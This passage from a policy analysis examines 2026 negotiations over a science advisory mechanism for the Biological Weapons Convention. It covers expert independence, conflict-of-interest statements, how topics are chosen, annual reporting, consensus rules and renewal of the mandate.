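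Cuba objected that nobody could verify the experts' statements, and that another paragraph already covered independence. Meyer, who has to sign a similar statement for his own ministry, kept asking whether states should blame the scientist or the country if an expert lies. France proposed that experts submit their statements before appointment, so that states could check them and reconsider. Peru wanted the duty to continue throughout the term, since conflicts can arise later. The United Kingdom suggested that the chair of the relevant body review the membership of anyone who had submitted an incomplete or inaccurate statement.

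Italy thought the risk to the reputations of the expert and the country would itself be a significant safeguard. Guthrie, who has made such declarations on advisory committees, writes in CBW Events that experts take them seriously because they can lose future roles and funding if they make a false one.

India proposed a compromise in which states would encourage experts to submit a statement voluntarily and in good faith, and nobody could hold a missing statement against them. It said that experience under the Chemical Weapons Convention may have raised concerns about politicisation. Panama answered that a voluntary statement could undermine the mechanism. Poland, citing previous experience with the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, said it had never seen a state abuse the board's rules to question a member's impartiality, even though the rules invite members to report each other's conflicts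 of interest. Poland's account is the better evidence because India did not name a case.

Near the end of the debate, Russia argued that if the aim was only trust, the best guarantee was nomination by a state party. Nomination might guard against private interests, such as shares in a company, if the government checks for them, but it doesn't address the expert's ties to that government, which are what other states are most likely to worry about. A compulsory statement of interests before appointment, updated when circumstances change, would at least show where the expert works and who pays for the research. Combined with the British proposal for a review, it would also answer most of Meyer's question. States did not resolve the matter that day, and it is not among the science paragraphs that CBW Events lists as agreed later in the week.

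### Can a government's nominee be independent?

States have long agreed that the experts should act in their individual capacity. France told the Working Group that the aim was an exchange between independent scientists, without the national positions that delegates hear in plenary. On 11 February 2026, Canada accepted a paragraph on the mechanism only provisionally, because it does not normally fund state representatives to attend meetings and wanted to see whether the experts would really be independent (UN transcript). The October draft is inconsistent on this point, since it also calls the members of the Review Group "expert representatives".

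An expert's independence depends largely on what their government can do if it dislikes the advice. The October draft gives governments no right to recall an expert mid-term. The committee's expenses would come from assessed contributions, and both bodies would meet in private. But a government can refuse to nominate the expert again, and in many cases it will also be the expert's employer. A scientist in a state laboratory may speak freely about whether a new technique works but be much more careful about that laboratory's own research. Members of the Review Group would have even less protection, because the draft does not cover their travel costs.

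The OPCW's board also draws its members from government nominees, but the organisation's Director-General appoints them, in consultation with states parties. The Director-General can pass over a weak candidate without a conference vote, and no single state can block the whole list. The board also has a clear procedure for conflicts of interest. According to Panama, a member can be asked either to abstain from the activity that creates the conflict or to stop taking part in the work affected.

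The BWC has no Director-General because it has no organisation of its own, and the ISU's role in the draft is administrative. The mechanism's chair would be the nearest substitute, but would be one government's nominee, serve for a year and only propose names for the conference to adopt. A Director-General would make it easier to fill the seats but would not necessarily make the members more independent, as Smallwood's findings on the OPCW board show.

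### Observers

Because meetings would be closed, the rules on observers would determine who else could hear the experts. Under the October draft, most observers would need the chair's written approval. A state with no expert in the Review Group could send an observer there without that approval if it gave seven days' notice, but it would have no similar right to attend the Reporting Committee.

The text discussed in February 2026 also required every observer to be a citizen of a state party. Australia pointed out that some observers would come from bodies such as the World Health Organization (WHO), and delegates asked whether the BWC should restrict the nationality of another organisation's experts. Egypt and Israel, for example, are not parties, so under this rule the WHO could not send an Egyptian or Israeli specialist. Delegates had not resolved this by the end of the 11 February discussion.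 An exception for international organisations would be a simple solution, since the chair would still have to approve each observer.

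## What the body would study, how it would report and what force its advice would have

Under the BWC Working Group's October 2025 draft, the experts would advise on developments that could be misused and those that could help states carry out or strengthen the Convention. They would also cover education and voluntary codes of conduct for scientists, regulation of the life sciences by governments and international bodies, and the sharing of new information so that countries can build up their own expertise. The list excludes very little, because its last item covers any other relevant development.

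The list doesn't mention verification. Annex I of the same draft would instead have the ISU collect experts' views and organise panels on subjects including verification measures. The experts could still take up verification under the catch-all item, if states let them.

In August 2026 states agreed on a fuller description of the job, under which the experts would "identify" and "prioritize" developments as well as monitor, assess and report on them. Prioritizing may prove the most useful of these tasks, because a foreign ministry with one official for all disarmament treaties needs to know which few papers out of thousands matter.

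### Who chooses the topics

Under the October draft, a Review Conference or Special Conference would set broad themes by consensus. Either the experts or states could then propose specific topics within a theme, and the annual Meeting of States Parties could assign them. For example, a conference might choose synthetic biology, and a later meeting might ask whether a small laboratory could now make a particular class of toxin. The body's members could also add an item to its agenda if it fell within the mandate.

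Russia wanted the text to specify that the mechanism considers scientific issues "upon request of the States Parties". It argued on 11 February 2026 that the members would be individuals rather than states, and so should not act on their own initiative. Cuba, Iran and Nicaragua agreed. According to the UN (2026) transcript, Austria objected that if scientists may look only where governments tell them to, "you will just see what you want to hear". Germany worried that the experts might need a new request for each task, and Norway wanted them free to look at developments unprompted.

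Austria has the better argument, because governments can ask only about science they have already heard of, and a body of this kind is most useful when it tells them about something they have missed. Guthrie made a related point that week in CBW Events. In practice, the wording of a question shapes the answer, and the experts often know things about the context that the people asking do not. Delegates without experience of science advice tend to imagine a simpler process in which officials pose a question, experts answer it and officials act.

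France was more concerned about speed. It said a topic could be obsolete by the time a Review Conference adopted it, so it proposed adopting specific topics at the annual meeting or through a silence procedure, in which a proposal passes unless a state objects by a deadline.

States settled part of this in August. On the 19th they replaced "upon their request" with "consistent with its terms of reference" in the description of the experts' reporting function, and Russia accepted the change. On the 21st they agreed on the paragraph about the Review Group's topics. In the version Meyer read out earlier that week, the group would discuss topics assigned by the Review Conference and "any additional topic approved by state parties". How states would approve an additional topic between conferences is less clear.

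The paragraph on broad themes is still open. Pakistan proposed a compromise on 21 August, but Russia wanted the whole paragraph in brackets because it considered both sentences linked to the principle of consensus. When Germany asked for brackets around "by consensus" as well, Russia preferred the Chair's older text. Pakistan then withdrew its version for the time being, according to the UN transcript.

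### Starting a temporary working group

Some questions need specialists whom neither standing body has. Under the October draft, states and experts would set up a temporary working group in five steps:

1. The Reporting Committee recommends a group to study one issue in depth.
2. The mechanism's chair consults the committee's members and proposes the group and its assignment to all states parties.
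3. The proposal goes through a written silence procedure. If no state objects and there is enough money, the group can go ahead.
4. The group's own chair, who must be the chair or a vice-chair of the mechanism, proposes members to the committee, up to a limit of 15.
5. The membership goes to all states under a second silence procedure.

One government could therefore block a group at two stages, first over its subject and then over its members. The draft does not require the government to give a reason, and provides no vote or appeal. The chair could rewrite the proposal and try again, or leave the matter to the next Review Conference.

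A state might also be able to object anonymously. In August, delegates discussed using the same silence procedure to approve donors to the cooperation fund, and some complained that it does not reveal who broke the silence. The ISU told them that silence procedures are common diplomatic practice but have no direct mandate in the Convention, and that states would have to negotiate any rules on openness themselves (UN transcript, 19 August). Publishing the objecting state's name would make a frivolous objection more embarrassing, though the state would keep its veto.

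Even without an objection, the process would be slow. The October draft required 30 days' notice of a group's meetings, and states raised this to 60 in February. If each silence procedure lasted two weeks, which is only a guess because the draft sets no length, the group would first meet about three months after the chair's proposal. Finding the money and the members would take longer.

The Chair had suggested a shorter notice period for emergency meetings. Russia wanted states parties to decide when to use it. It also asked what a scientific emergency could be, arguing that nothing in science can change in a month. The United States replied that 15 scientists know their own schedules. Australia then suggested dropping the word "emergency" and letting the group's members agree to meet sooner, and Russia accepted. This was sensible, although it speeds up only the last stage of the process.

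The limit of 15 applies to members, who must be citizens of states parties. The group's chair could invite other specialists from universities, industry and elsewhere to contribute to its meetings. Its report would go to both standing bodies and then to the next Meeting of States Parties.

In February some delegations wanted only Review Conferences to have the power to create such groups, while others warned that this could mean waiting up to five years. On 20 August 2026 states agreed on the paragraph about creating them, with new wording that a group "may be established for a specific time". CBW Events reports only that change, so the October draft is still the fullest account of who would have to approve a group.

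### The dispute over annual reports

The argument over reporting on 18 August began with a misunderstanding about brackets. The draft required the Reporting Committee to write an annual report, followed by the bracketed words "for consideration by the Review Conference". Meyer asked whether he could remove the brackets, and nobody objected. Russia took this to mean that the words stayed, while South Korea, France and Panama had thought they were deleting the words.

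The wording could delay the advice by years. The United Kingdom said that holding five annual reports until the conference "seriously undermines the value of that scientific advice". Germany, Spain and Singapore also wanted yearly reporting, and Panama pointed out that nobody expected cooperation projects to wait five years for approval. The United States proposed that the committee report annually to the Meeting of States Parties.

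Russia replied that Article XII, the review provision, still assigns the consideration of new science to the Review Conference. Cuba also opposed the American wording, partly because the draft already mentioned an annual report and partly because it named the annual meeting.

Article XII only partly supports Russia's position. It requires the Review Conference to take account of new science, but this does not justify keeping states from reading about that science earlier. States discussed science at their annual expert meetings for years under the same article. Russia has a stronger case if its concern is where states draw formal conclusions from the science, since those decisions belong to the Review Conference.

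Iran proposed instead that, in the year before a Review Conference, the committee send a consolidated report to the Review Group, which would consider it and submit its own advice to the conference. This would give experts from every interested country a say in the final text, but if the group worked by consensus, any one of them could hold it up. According to the UN transcript, Germany pointed out that the committee meets after the Review Group, so the group might have no chance to consider the report before the conference.

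Meyer complained that they had "just lost half an hour for nothing" and moved on. The next day a small group led by Pakistan found a solution, which the plenary accepted within minutes. The experts' annual reports go to states parties as they are finished. In the year of a Review Conference, the ISU combines all the reports since the previous conference into one document and sends it to the conference for consideration.

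Accounts differ on which body sends the annual reports. CBW Events describes the Review Group as reporting every year and quotes the phrase "through the Review Group" as part of the deal. But in the UN transcript, Pakistan describes an annual report that the Reporting Committee prepares and sends to states, and Iran withdraws its proposed phrase "through the Review Group". The transcript is probably more reliable, despite its speech-recognition errors, because it records the exchange itself. If so, the deal did not shift control of the reports to the larger Review Group.

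The states that wanted annual advice get it, and Pakistan said explicitly that reports should not end up "piling in the cold storage". Iran gave up the extra stage it wanted, while Russia keeps the Review Conference as the place where states formally consider the science, and the text doesn't give the annual meeting a new role.

The October draft called for a broad study of the science before each Review Conference, and the August text called for a consolidated report in the year before. A compilation would lose this overview because it only collects old reports. Unless the committee uses its last annual report to update them, delegates in 2032 may have to work out for themselves which findings from 2028 still hold.

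### What happens to a finding from early 2028

Suppose the 2027 Review Conference creates the mechanism and fills its seats without delay, which is optimistic. Suppose also that in February 2028 the Review Group concludes that a new machine lets an ordinary laboratory make a toxin that once required a specialised factory. The Reporting Committee would then examine the claim at its two meetings, perhaps in May and September, and add recommendations.

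With annual reporting, governments would have the report by December 2028, about ten months after the finding. Exporting countries could review their licensing rules in 2029, and importing countries could check who is buying the machines. The experts could also propose a temporary working group to test how easily the machine works outside the maker's laboratory.

If reports went only to the Review Conference, states would receive the finding in 2032, at least four years after the experts made it. By then the machine might be common, or a better one might have replaced it. Some governments would no doubt hear of it earlier from their own scientists, but governments without such scientists need the mechanism most.

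Annual reporting also has delays. Findings published in April 2028, after the Review Group has met, might not reach states by the normal route until December 2029. Under the August compromise, states might still have to wait until 2032 to make a joint decision, because they have not agreed whether the annual meeting can make one.

### Consensus among scientists and among states

Meyer sent the other open issues to small groups on 19 August but again kept back the issues of consensus and the Meeting of States Parties, according to the UN's *5th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*. These two issues affect the whole package, and neither had been resolved when the session closed.

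The October draft requires both standing bodies and the temporary groups to adopt their reports by consensus, "including different and any minority views". Experts who disagree can therefore still adopt a report. For example, if 24 members of the committee think that a technique is within reach of a small laboratory and one does not, all 25 can approve a report that gives both opinions and the reasons for them. In February many of the delegations that called for consensus reports accepted this kind of text.

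The draft has no fallback if a single dissenting member refuses to approve any report that contains the majority's view. The steering group for the cooperation mechanism would only have to "make every effort" to reach consensus, and failing that would follow the Review Conference's rules, which allow votes. The scientists would therefore be under a stricter rule than the states overseeing the cooperation projects, even though a scientific report commits nobody to anything.

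Cuba argued in February that scientists already work by consensus and that nobody should fear it. But scientists reach consensus when the evidence persuades most of them, and a dissenter cannot stop the others from publishing, as one can under the diplomatic rule. On 20 August 2026, UNIDIR and the ISU held an event on the mechanism's design with speakers from other advisory bodies, including the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board. According to UNIDIR (2026), speakers said that openly recording dissent in the final report can be a legitimate result, and often a more useful one. Diplomats can learn more from a clear account of a disagreement than from wording made vague so that everyone will accept it.

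If the members could not agree on a report, a simple fallback would be to let the chair issue it with all their views attached. This would let a minority be heard without allowing it to block publication.

The words "by consensus" also appear where the draft describes decisions by states, such as the choice of themes. In February, Panama, Canada, Germany and several others wanted to delete them, arguing that the Working Group cannot tell a Review Conference how to conduct its business. Austria called adding them a red line because it would in effect change the rules of procedure. Iran and Nicaragua wanted to keep them. States have never voted, so deleting the words might change little in practice, but keeping them would rule out a vote even as a last resort.

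### Whether the annual meeting can direct the body

The October draft would have the annual Meeting of States Parties manage the mechanism's work. The meeting would assign topics and could amend the regulations. Russia, for one, opposes giving it such powers. States disagree over whether the annual meeting can take decisions or only the Review Conference can, but everyone accepts that the annual meeting will continue.

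Supporters of a stronger annual meeting worry that the Review Conference might fail to complete one of its tasks. If it cannot agree on themes, for instance, the experts might have little to do for five years. The conference has handed over unfinished business before, when it left the work programme to the 2017 meeting. States that want to keep these powers with the Review Conference can point out that it is the treaty's main political body, and that a small delegation may find it easier to prepare for one large conference than to guard its interests every December.

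Drafters have been avoiding the dispute by not naming the meeting. Additional topics need approval by "state parties", annual reports go to states parties, and states "meet informally" to fill vacancies. When the United States tried to name the Meeting of States Parties in the reporting paragraph, Meyer replied that writing only "State Parties" would solve the problem. That wording solves the drafting problem, but the first time states disagree about a topic, they will also have to agree on where and how to decide.

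A stronger annual meeting would not guarantee quick decisions either, because it also works by consensus in practice and can fail, as it did in December 2025. It would be most useful for routine matters that few governments have reason to oppose, such as approving a topic or adjusting a budget.

### Advice that binds nobody

The draft decision states that the mechanism "is not intended to possess decision-making authority or rights on matters of policy". No state appears to have sought such authority for it, and nobody has proposed that governments must follow its advice. The United States, which pressed for annual reports, described the experts' roles as advisory, and the speakers at the UNIDIR event agreed that any mechanism should remain strictly advisory. The disputes over consensus and the annual meeting are about who controls the advice.

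A government could still use a finding to change its laboratory rules or export licensing without asking anyone. States at a Review Conference could draw on it when they agree on how the Convention applies to a new technology. Under the October draft, the steering group for cooperation would work with the experts to identify discoveries that make new joint projects possible, which would give countries interested mainly in peaceful uses a reason to read the reports.

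States could easily ignore the body's reports. Under the October draft, the reports would be presented to the annual meeting, but states would not have to discuss them or explain why they reject a recommendation. The ISU "may" post findings online, so publication is not certain. If only governments saw the reports, outside scientists could not check them and journalists could not ask ministers about them.

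The impact of the advice would depend heavily on how readable the reports were. According to UNIDIR, one lesson from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board is that scientific advice has an impact only after someone has put it in terms diplomats can use, and that short briefs and informal briefings help. The October draft provides mainly for formal documents: the Review Group's review, the committee's report, reports from temporary groups, the chair's annual summary and, for each Review Conference, a broad study and a report on the assigned topics.

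In February some delegations thought that this was too many reports. Others distinguished "factual" reports from "substantive" ones without defining either. Guthrie warned in CBW Events that being too prescriptive now could lock the mechanism into a poor style of reporting, which would harm both cooperation and security. He is right about the form of the reports, but their date and recipient should be fixed, because otherwise a government that disliked a finding could try to delay it. The August compromise settles the recipient and a yearly schedule, and the experts could be left to decide how long a report each question needs.

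### Renewal

States decide by consensus, so if the mechanism's mandate needs renewal, any one state can end the mechanism by refusing to agree. A mandate that continues by default would instead let any one state block a decision to end it.

On 18 August 2026 states agreed that the Review Conference would review the mechanism's work, decide on any changes to make it more effective and "decide on the renewal of its mandate". The only wording still unsettled is "by consensus". For a body created in 2027, the first renewal decision would come in 2032, at the same conference that receives the compilation of its reports. As that date approached, experts who want the mechanism to survive would have a reason to avoid offending any government. If the mandate continued by default, much of that pressure would go away, and the conference could still review the body and change how it works.
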